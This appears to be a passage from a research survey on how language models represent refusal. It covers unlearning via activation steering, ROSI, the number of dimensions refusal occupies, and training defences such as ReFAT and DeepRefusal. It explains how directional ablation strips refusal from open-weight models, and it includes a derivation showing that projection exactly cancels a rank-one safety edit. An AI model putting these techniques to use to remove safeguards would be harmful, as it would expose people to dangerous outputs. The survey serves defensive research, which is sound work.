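For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is about three in a billion.

They then asked what happens if the vector does stand for something. They trained linear probes to detect concepts such as truthfulness, positive sentiment and refusal, took each probe's weights as a concept vector λ of length one, and tried two targets for the forget set:

Addition: t = h₀(x) + cλ

Ablation: t = h₀(x) − c(λᵀh₀(x))λ

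Adding a concept vector worked about as well for unlearning as adding a random one, but the concept vector also changed the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. The truthfulness vector raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy on one form of TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods, from 39.0% to 44.9%, while a random vector left it at 38.4%. The refusal vector raised the share of harmless instructions that Llama-3-8B refused from 3.8% to 100%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the refusals.

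Ablation can do the reverse. When the training removed the refusal vector from activations on the forget set, Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions, which unlearning is meant to reduce, fell from 58.7% to 38.4%. Refusals were counted by matching stock phrases, but changes this large are unlikely to be an artefact of that method.

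Training on hazardous text probably affects unrelated requests because the retain term protects only text resembling the retain set, which consisted of Wikipedia articles, and chat instructions look rather different. Random vectors seem to affect unrelated requests too. In one run with a random vector, Mistral-7B gave neither of the two permitted labels for 93.2% of positive film reviews. A concept vector has its effect in a direction that later layers already use, so it changes behaviour in a recognisable way instead of producing noise.

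Dang and colleagues accept that their edits may be "superficial masking" and do not claim to have erased knowledge from the weights.

### Hidden and absent knowledge

As in fairness work, the defender must block every method of recovering the suppressed information, while the attacker needs only one that works. Łucki and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg's study of "debiased" word vectors as a precedent. Attacking an unlearned language model is easier in one respect. A fairness attacker has to train a classifier, but the language model already contains layers that can turn the hazardous knowledge into answers, so the attacker may only need to restore those layers' usual inputs.

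A low score therefore cannot show that knowledge is gone. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, with MMLU almost unchanged. All the knowledge was still in the weights, so anyone running the model without the redirection would have had access to it.

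In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They let an attacker fine-tune the model on some of the facts a method was supposed to have removed, then tested the model on other facts from the same collection that could not be inferred from the first group. Fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, which could not have happened if unlearning had removed the second group from the weights. Deeb and Roger also warn that tests may overstate how well a method works if they use facts that a model learned in a short extra round of training, because facts from pretraining seem harder to remove.

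Another test compares an unlearned model with one that never saw the material. If unlearning worked, the unlearned model should relearn the material no faster than the other model learns it. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) ran this test on the Harry Potter books. Fine-tuning reversed NPO within 10 steps. The paper's own models learn from the outset to keep such knowledge in a part that developers can switch off. With that part switched off, they relearned the books at about the same rate as a model trained without them. Developers releasing open weights would presumably have to delete that part first, since users could otherwise switch it back on.

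Newer methods of editing a finished model are still vulnerable to fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood it. Reapplying the unlearning update afterwards restored some of the effect. That could help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and keeps the weights, but not one that has released them.

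### Leaving the material out of training

Developers can remove hazardous documents from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. The model then has no hazardous knowledge to suppress, so an attacker has no suppressing signal to find and cancel and must teach the model the subject instead.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers. One version of the filter removed all flagged documents, 8–9% of the total, and another used a classifier to restore some of them in the last phase of training. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much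 as safeguards added after training could withstand.

Fine-tuning on text that isn't hazardous can also show whether hazardous knowledge is hidden in a model or absent from it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, which teach little about biological threats. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that, like RMU, scrambles activations on harmful text, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

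Two later comparisons included RMU itself. Both used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and measured how much medical text an attacker needs before a protected model predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing a filter that blanked out individual medical tokens took 13 times as many. Before the attack, the RMU model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, so RMU's initial effect was a poor guide to how long it would last.

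*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi updated the model to be worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The table shows how many million tokens an attacker then needed.

| Safeguard | 113-million-parameter model | 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
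| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining made the larger model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone, while RMU added little. But even 2.09 million tokens of retraining is only about 0.01% of what the larger model saw in pretraining, and every model eventually reached the unfiltered model's level.

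These figures seem inconsistent with the 300 million tokens in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, probably partly because the experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on specific facts. Those models were also larger, and the topic was much narrower than medicine. The evidence supports the claim that absent knowledge takes more work to restore than hidden knowledge, by a factor that ranges from 1.5 to well over ten depending on the filter and the test.

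Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models answered hazardous questions. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

### Rank-One Safety Injection

Filtering removes knowledge before training, at the cost of training a new model. At the other extreme is an edit to a finished model that needs no training at all. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, proposed Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), which uses the refusal direction to strengthen refusal. It changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

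W′ = W + α r̂ w̄ᵀ

r̂ is the refusal direction, α sets the strength, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an internal vector z, the edited matrix produces

W′z = Wz + α(w̄ᵀz) r̂

Because w̄ is the average row, w̄ᵀz is the average of the entries of the original output Wz. If that output is (1, 2, 3), with average 2, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 0.5, the edit adds 0.5 × 2 × r̂, which gives (1.6, 2.8, 3). Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the effect as a small, consistent push towards refusal. But under the formula, the size of the push varies with the input, and the edit would push an output with a negative average away from refusal. Support for the method therefore comes more from its results than from the formula.

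The ROSI experiments covered nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six of them already refused more than 95% of a set of 550 harmful requests, so they had little room to improve. Models that had refused less often gained more. Yi-6B's refusal rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2's from 79.5% to 92.7%. The edit also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusal. On one set of jailbreaks, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. No model's MMLU score changed by more than 0.6 points. The main drawback was that the smallest models refused more harmless requests. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 98.6% of such requests before the edit and 91.4% after it.

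ROSI can also restore refusals that were deliberately trained away. The Dolphin models are open models fine-tuned to ignore safety. They refuse so little that a difference in means from their activations may not capture refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore computed the direction while a system prompt told the model to reject harmful requests, then removed the prompt. Safe responses rose from 65.8% to 100% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.0% to 86.0% in a 3-billion-parameter one. When they computed the direction without the prompt, three of the four models became less safe than before the edit. The success of a rank-one edit, whether made by a defender or an attacker, depends on how well its direction captures refusal.

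### Reversing a rank-one edit

The main experiments measure ROSI against harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, which are what users of a hosted model can send. Someone with the weights can also ablate the refusal direction. Let the safeguard add any update of the form r̂vᵀ, of which ROSI is the case v = αw̄. The projection that removes r̂ gives

(I − r̂r̂ᵀ)(W + r̂vᵀ) = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W + (r̂ − r̂(r̂ᵀr̂))vᵀ

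Since r̂ has length one, r̂ᵀr̂ = 1 and the last bracket is zero. This leaves (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W, which does not contain v. In the example, (1.6, 2.8, 3) and the original output (1, 2, 3) both project to (−0.32, 0.24, 3).

The cancellation is exact for any strength α and any choice of v. If an attacker projects r̂ out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the protected model has the same weights as the unprotected model after the same projection. The projection does not restore the original W, because it also removes whatever W wrote along r̂, including the refusal signal from before ROSI. If the unedited model is already public, an attacker can download it instead.

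The result assumes that the attacker knows r̂. As with mean projection, an estimate that is off by an angle θ leaves a fraction sin θ of the added update in place, or half of it at 30 degrees. A defender could raise α so that even the remainder had an effect, but this would probably make the model refuse more harmless requests. Experiments are needed to determine how well an attacker can estimate the direction on the edited model.

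It also assumes that the model does not change after the edit. If the developer trains it further and this changes W by a matrix D, the projection leaves (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)(W + D). Any part of D that writes along other directions survives, and if the training taught the model to refuse through those directions, refusal may survive too. Results from Łucki and colleagues suggest that trained safeguards differ in how far they spread across directions. Removing directions restored the RMU model's accuracy completely, but the same kind of edit brought the NPO model only to 45.1% and the refusal-trained model to 50.7%.

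## How many dimensions refusal occupies

Researchers have reported a single direction that controls refusal, cones of refusal directions spanning up to five dimensions, and separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal. The experiments measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

### Encoding, control and removal

Refusal's encoding dimension is the number of directions that carry information about whether the model will refuse. Its control dimension is the smallest number of directions along which someone must push activations to switch refusal on and off. Its removal dimension is the smallest number of directions someone must delete to stop the model from refusing.

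Suppose a model has two signals, p and q. Violent requests have the values (4, 0), fraudulent requests (0, 4) and harmless requests (0, 0). A "pooled" model adds the two signals before deciding, while a "separate" model checks each one:

| | Pooled: refuses if p + q > 1 | Separate: refuses if p > 1 or q > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding dimension | 2 | 2 |
| Control dimension | 1 | 1 |
| Removal dimension | 1 | 2 |

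Adding (5, 5) makes either model refuse a harmless request, and subtracting it makes either model answer a harmful one, so one direction controls refusal in both. With equal numbers of violent and fraudulent requests, the difference in means is (2, 2), which lies on the diagonal. Projecting out the diagonal turns (4, 0) into (2, −2) and (0, 4) into (−2, 2). The coordinates now sum to zero, so the pooled model answers everything. The separate model still refuses every harmful request because one coordinate is 2. Removing any other single direction would also leave it refusing at least one kind of harmful request, because the p left in violent requests and the q left in fraudulent ones always add up to 4, so at least one of them is above 1.

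Experiments can easily set an upper limit on the removal dimension, but rarely a lower one. If deleting three directions ends refusal, the removal dimension is at most three, but if refusal survives, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong three. There is a precedent in work on gender in word vectors, where iterative nullspace projection (INLP) needed dozens of rounds to hide gender from linear classifiers, while one well-chosen projection did about as well.

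### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They required two things of a direction. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its behaviour on harmless ones alone. They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N such that every combination

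λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

also meets both requirements. Such a set of combinations is a concept cone. The weights cannot be negative because a negative weight would push against refusal.

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models it tested. But among 256 directions sampled from each cone, the weakest became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest).

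The cones show that no single direction is *the* refusal direction, but not that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Even a model with one simple decision rule can contain a cone. Suppose every harmful prompt has p = 4 and q = 4, and the model refuses if p + q exceeds 5. Removing either p or q leaves a sum of 4, and removing any direction between them leaves less. Removing any of these directions therefore ends refusal, and adding any of them can cause it, so the whole quarter-plane between p and q is a two-dimensional cone.

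In this example, the second signal makes the model more fragile because losing either signal stops the model from refusing. With a threshold of 3, the model would still refuse after losing either one. Whether an extra signal is a backup or a weak point therefore depends on how later layers combine the signals.

### Why perpendicular directions can depend on each other

If two directions r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation x does not change the component along r:

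rᵀ(x − v vᵀx) = rᵀx

This holds only at the layer where the removal takes place. A later layer can read v and write the result along r. Suppose v is 4 for a harmful prompt, and a later layer adds half of that, 2, along r. If someone removes v before that layer, the component along r stays at zero. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence between the difference-in-means direction and a refusal direction perpendicular to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

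They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ satisfy it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x after removing μ, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. In other words, removing one does not change how strongly the activations express the other, whether directly or through later computation.

Wollschläger and colleagues penalised violations of this condition and found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of one another. Removing any one of these directions had less effect than removing the difference in means. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the first produced harmful answers to about 36% of requests, compared with 79% for the difference in means. But removing four or more together was more effective than removing the difference in means alone. Combining difference-in-means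 directions from several layers brought no such gain.

This is the strongest evidence that refusal does not all pass through the difference-in-means direction. If one of the new directions fed into the difference-in-means direction, removing the new one would have weakened it. Their effects could still combine later in the network, however. In the pooled model, p and q never affect each other, but both contribute to the same sum. The search also left the final layers out of its penalty, so it would not have ruled out signals that combine there.

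### Small directions that feed a dominant one

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, then fitted an affine map from its activations before training to those after. They applied singular value decomposition to the change to get a ranked list of directions.

The dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse. Smaller directions responded to typical features of jailbreaks, such as hypothetical framing, role play, and instructions to begin with an agreeable phrase. Pan and colleagues estimated how much each direction contributed to the dominant direction at a later layer. The dominant direction at the earlier layer scored 0.517, while these smaller directions scored between −0.108 and 0.094. Hypothetical framing had the negative score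 and made refusal less likely.

Removing one of the small directions stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks but did not affect its refusals of the others. Suppressing most of the small directions together reduced refusals, even with the dominant direction unedited. The small directions in this model are therefore inputs to the dominant one, so they add to the encoding dimension but would not sustain refusal if the dominant direction were removed.

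Estimates of the encoding dimension also depend on the counting method. Pan and colleagues counted the directions needed to explain a chosen share of the change. They found one direction in the early layers and a peak around layer 20 of 32. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Squared singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 10/8 = 1.25, although counting every direction would give three.

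The same paper suggests why refusal might occupy so few dimensions. Training a model to begin a refusal with a given token pushes its final activations towards that token's output vector. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same token, all the examples push partly in one direction. The stable rank of the matrix of first tokens is exactly 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if they all begin with the same token, and 4 if a quarter begin with the most common one. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the changes from such training partly overlapped with the refusal subspace.

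A result from another small model fits this explanation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) split the refusal direction into features associated with the wording of refusals, and only the feature that produced the opening token had the causal effect.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse because they lack the information or the ability to help. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of these directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

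Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. At the strength the paper tabulates, Gemma refused at least 92% of both with every direction. Rates that high leave little room for the directions to differ, but the paper reports a similar trade-off at weaker strengths. The directions differed more in the wording they produced. The one from prompts that treated the model as a person made Gemma stress that it wasn't human, while the one from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion.

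Removing the directions gave a different picture:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a single set (range over 11 sets) | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| From a mixture of all 11 sets | 87% | 70% | 81% |

The figures are the shares of previously refused harmful requests that the model no longer refused. A shared component could explain why the mixture works so much better. Suppose each of the 11 unit vectors has a component of 0.71 along a common direction and another of 0.71 along its own direction, which is perpendicular to all the others. Any two vectors then have a cosine of 0.5, as in the measurements. Averaging all 11 leaves the common component at 0.71 but shrinks the rest to 0.71/√11 = 0.21, so the average has a cosine of 0.96 with the common direction.

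The exact removal figures are uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The text describes safety refusals collapsing when the main safety direction is removed, but in the table, removing it ends only 2–14% of refusals. However, a second analysis also points to a common core. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features. Some features recurred across the sets, and a longer list appeared only in particular kinds of refusal.

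Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a larger overlap using more closely matched prompts. They built 213 groups of four prompts, each with one request the model should refuse because it lacks the knowledge, one it should refuse for safety, and a nearly identical answerable version of each. In six models, the cosine between the average shifts for the two kinds of refusal was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. Matching removes many differences in topic, which may be why these cosines are higher than those for the 11 sets.

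Son and colleagues also report that each shift has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the direction halfway between the two. This is not separate evidence, because the projections follow from the cosines. A cosine of 0.70, for example, gives √((1 + 0.70)/2) = 0.92. Their classifier results are more informative. Classifiers trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of knowledge refusals correctly, but those trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% accuracy on safety refusals. The two kinds diverged more clearly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and later specifies why.

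Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, argue instead that different kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, they compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. Removing features aligned with the harmful-content direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing features aligned with the self-reference direction cut refusals of questions about the model from 100% to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

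Adding the harmful-content direction could also change the wording of a refusal without ending it. When the direction was added as the model declined questions about itself, the model still refused at least 80% of the time, but terms such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced at most 2.2 per 100 tokens.

The selective removals do not show whether the mechanisms are separate, because removing p would stop refusals of violent requests but not of fraudulent ones in both the pooled and the separate model. Khindkar and Povarova also argue that the two directions had their effects at different depths, but at the latest layer they tested, removing the harmful-content features also weakened refusals of questions about the model, as one would expect if the two signals eventually meet. Each removal test used only 10 to 20 prompts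 per category. Much of the fall to 35% came from the model replacing formal refusals with softer deflections, and the change in how much it disclosed was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Refusing on instruction

A model can also refuse because the prompt tells it to. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares this with refusal that comes from safety training. It defines a behaviour as t-dimensionally steerable if using more directions improves control up to t directions but brings little improvement beyond that. Control means both inducing the behaviour by adding the directions and suppressing it by removing them, with coherent answers in both cases, so the definition covers the control and removal dimensions together.

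By this measure, safety refusal was one-dimensional in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Three ways of choosing the direction gave different vectors with similar effects, which fits the idea of cones. For general refusal, in which the model was told to decline every request, even five directions were not enough for reliable control. Some of the Qwen results are hard to interpret because removing three or five directions also made Qwen's answers less coherent, and incoherence lowers the score.

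One direction was also enough when the prompt told the model to refuse only harmful requests. The older Llama-2 models, by contrast, kept refusing most harmful requests after ablation when their default system prompt was present. Both results concern safety instructions, so the difference may come from the models or from the wording of the prompts. Either way, a model's removal dimension can be one for one kind of refusal and higher for another.

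### Models that survive the loss of one direction

The clearest evidence for a higher removal dimension in safety refusal comes from the Qwen 3 family, whose models reason at length before answering. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ranked directions by how strongly a classifier of harmful prompts depended on them and measured the attack success rate after removing one, three or five:

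| Model | None removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing the difference in means did no better in the two largest models, at 7% and 6%. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also reports that removing several related directions suppresses refusal more than removing one.

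Winninger concludes that refusal in larger reasoning models is multidimensional. Size alone cannot explain this, because Wollschläger and colleagues measured a 76% attack success rate after removing one direction from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The newer models differ from Qwen 2.5 in training and reasoning, and either difference could spread refusal over more directions or make the right direction harder to find.

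The removal dimension might still be one, with the top direction an imperfect estimate of a single true direction. Tests of whether the directions could cause refusal make this more plausible. In Qwen3 8B, the top direction induced refusals of harmless requests. The second did so for some sentences but soon made the output incoherent, and the rest had almost no effect. If the top direction is an imperfect estimate, removing it leaves part of the true direction behind. Removing further directions could then delete more of that remainder, even if none of them causes refusal by itself.

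Removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models unchanged, so the extra removals were not just damaging these models at random. In the smallest model, however, random removals raised the attack success rate from 22% to 45%. Winninger also warns that it is difficult to judge whether an answer is truly harmful and that different judges give different scores.

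### Redundancy across layers

Refusal can also be redundant across layers, even when it uses only one direction. Suppose three layers each add 2 along the refusal direction r̂, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 3. Removing any one layer's contribution leaves 4, so the model still refuses. Projecting r̂ out at every layer leaves 0, so the model no longer refuses, despite the redundancy across layers.

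An informal replication of the single-direction experiment on Llama-3.1-8B removed each layer's own difference in means instead of using one direction throughout, and refusals fell to about 3%. Leaving out the layer with the strongest effect barely changed the result, so no single layer's removal was necessary. However, using one direction at every layer worked just as well. The test covered one model and counted refusals by keyword, so it is weak evidence.

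*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) studied redundancy among the components before the point where refusal is steered. In four models, 28–48% of these components reproduced 88–101% of the full steering effect. The remaining components produced 18% of the effect in Mistral-3.2-Small and 35% in Qwen3-4B, so those two models have some redundancy.

Different sets of weights can also produce refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of selecting the 1% of a model's weights most relevant to refusal. The selections overlapped by only 3–6%, yet editing either one could install refusal in all four models tested. This shows that there are many ways to build refusal, but it doesn't show that a model already uses several of them at once. Different weights may also write along the same direction, in which case a single projection would remove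 what they all write.

Some refusal features may become active only when someone suppresses earlier ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found such "hydra" features. As with self-repair, these features could restore refusal only along a direction the attacker left in place.

### Transfer between architectures

State-space models such as Falcon-Mamba are recurrent and do not use attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tests whether these models represent refusal in the same way as transformers. It fits a rotation that aligns two models' activations on the same prompts. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it has much less freedom than a general linear map to create a spurious match.

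After the rotation, a probe trained on a transformer could recognise harmful requests in the state-space model. On a difficult category left out of training, it reached an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the state-space model's own probe. Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts reduced the transferred probe's AUROC to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. Removing a transferred refusal direction made the receiving model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, while removing a random direction had a far smaller effect. The transfer was weaker for RWKV-6, another recurrent design.

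The models probably share this structure because they learned from similar text and examples of refusal, so an unusual architecture alone is unlikely to protect refusal. The transfer is weak evidence of how many dimensions refusal occupies, since a rotation can map a five-dimensional subspace from one model to another as easily as a single line.

### Consequences for robustness

A higher encoding dimension does not protect a model if all the directions act through one shared control. The mixed direction removed most refusals in three models even though the 11 separate directions were quite different. A model can resist such an attack only if several signals can each trigger refusal independently, as in the separate model.

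Even then, having to remove three or five directions would add little difficulty for an attacker. Deleting five directions is the same kind of edit as deleting one, with rank five instead of rank one, in a space of thousands of dimensions. Qwen3 8B kept its MMLU score after several removals. The 14-billion-parameter model did lose some accuracy, which Winninger could not explain. Extra directions would substantially hinder the attacker only if they were numerous, hard to find, or so important to the model's other abilities that removing them did serious damage.

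Refusal can have several causes even if a single direction controls it. Models refuse because they recognise harm, lack knowledge or follow an instruction, and an attacker can interfere with those causes without touching the direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found text that, when added to harmful prompts, weakened one of their independent directions and led to harmful answers 36% of the time. A defence that guards only the dominant direction could miss such failures, and so could a narrow test. The Llama model that lost one small direction still refused most jailbreaks, so the problem would not have shown up in a test set without the affected family of jailbreaks.

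## Training refusal to survive the loss of its direction

In the *a*-and-*b* example, ordinary safety training did not push the model to use its backup signal, *b*, because *a* already produced the right responses. If a developer sets *a* to zero during training and still rewards refusal, the rule that reads only *a* fails, so the model has to learn to read *b*.

### Removing one direction during training

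Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) came to this idea by studying jailbreak prompts in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They tested four quite different ways of writing jailbreaks and found that all four moved a model's activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its value before the jailbreak, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. Removing the direction could therefore simulate many jailbreaks with little compute.

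Their method, ReFAT, estimates the refusal direction at each layer from small samples of harmful and harmless requests, and repeats the estimate every few training steps because the model keeps changing. When a harmful request comes up, ReFAT removes the direction at every layer with probability p, and trains the model to refuse whether or not the direction is there. It leaves the activations for harmless requests alone and trains the model to answer them. The loss, averaged over examples, is

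L = −p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

After training, the model runs without any intervention. Yu and colleagues tested three models under directional ablation:

| Model | Attack success, original | After ordinary refusal training | After ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
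| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column shows results from training on the same refusals without removing the direction, so removing it accounts for much of the gain. The side effects were small. MMLU scores moved by less than one point, and conversation scores fell slightly. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 92.4%, but ordinary refusal training caused the same drop.

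Under ablation, the trained Llama model often began in a friendly, compliant tone and then refused. Apparently the old direction still influenced the opening words, while a different signal caused the refusal. That signal failed to stop some jailbreaks that pushed the model into another language or into slang. The requests used to estimate the direction did not include either.

DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computes one direction from the original model and keeps it fixed. During training, it makes a random choice for each layer and another for each token, and removes the direction only where both come up:

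h′ = h − QM(r̂ᵀh) r̂

Q and M are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.5 the method therefore edits about a quarter of the activations, and the model has to restore refusal from what is left. Anyone running an open-weight model can also write the start of its response, so some training examples begin the response with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then require a refusal. This teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

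Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama-3 8B. The last column covers harmless requests that look risky.

| p | Attack success after ablation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Protection appears abruptly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, and above 0.5 more ablation mostly adds unnecessary refusals. (The paper's main results give 0.2% instead of 3.3% for p = 0.5.) Conversation scores fell on all four models tested, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of ten on Llama-3. Ordinary refusal training lowered that score to 6.27, so DeepRefusal accounts for only part of the loss.

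DeepRefusal protected Llama-2 7B less completely. After the training, removing the original model's refusal direction no longer produced any harmful answers, but removing a direction estimated on the defended model produced them for 36.9% of requests. Training had apparently moved some of the control of refusal to a different direction, which an attacker could still estimate.

It is also unclear how well ReFAT's results replicate. When Xie and colleagues re-estimated the direction during training, as ReFAT does, ablation succeeded on 75.8% of requests to Llama-3. They found that the re-estimated direction was unstable and often failed to control refusal. Their variant differed from ReFAT in other ways, so this is not a direct replication. However, in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparisons because they could not reliably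 reproduce its results.

Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) takes its name from "abliteration", the common term for directional ablation built into a model's weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning often fail against simpler attacks, and proposed ART as a partial remedy. At each training step, ART estimates a direction for every layer, simulates an edit with each, and keeps the edited model that finds harmful answers most likely. It then minimises

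L = −γ₁ log(CE of harmful answers in the edited model) + γ₂ (CE of acceptable answers in the unedited model)

CE is cross-entropy, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the terms. The first term makes harmful answers less likely after the attack. ART computes its gradient on the edited weights but applies it to the original ones, a shortcut that avoids backpropagating through the edit.

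ReFAT and DeepRefusal reward a refusal when the direction is missing, whereas ART's first term penalises the harmful answer, so an edited model could in principle satisfy it by writing nonsense. ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49% on Gemma-3 1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1 8B. These figures count the best of many attempts at each request, so they are higher than a single attempt would give. The Gemma model refused 11% of ordinary harmless instructions after ART and none before. ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, which succeeded on about 77% of requests with or without it.

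### Changing how the model refuses

Developers can also change the refusals in the training data instead of intervening on activations. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* linked the low rank of refusal to repetitive opening words. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), who also proposed Rank-One Safety Injection, similarly suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the signal. They had GPT-4o write 4,289 extended refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers. The models are trained only to predict each response, as in standard fine-tuning, so the method needs no estimate of a refusal direction.

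| Model | Refusals after ablation, original | Refusals after ablation, extended-refusal model | MMLU of extended-refusal model, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4%, 41.8% |
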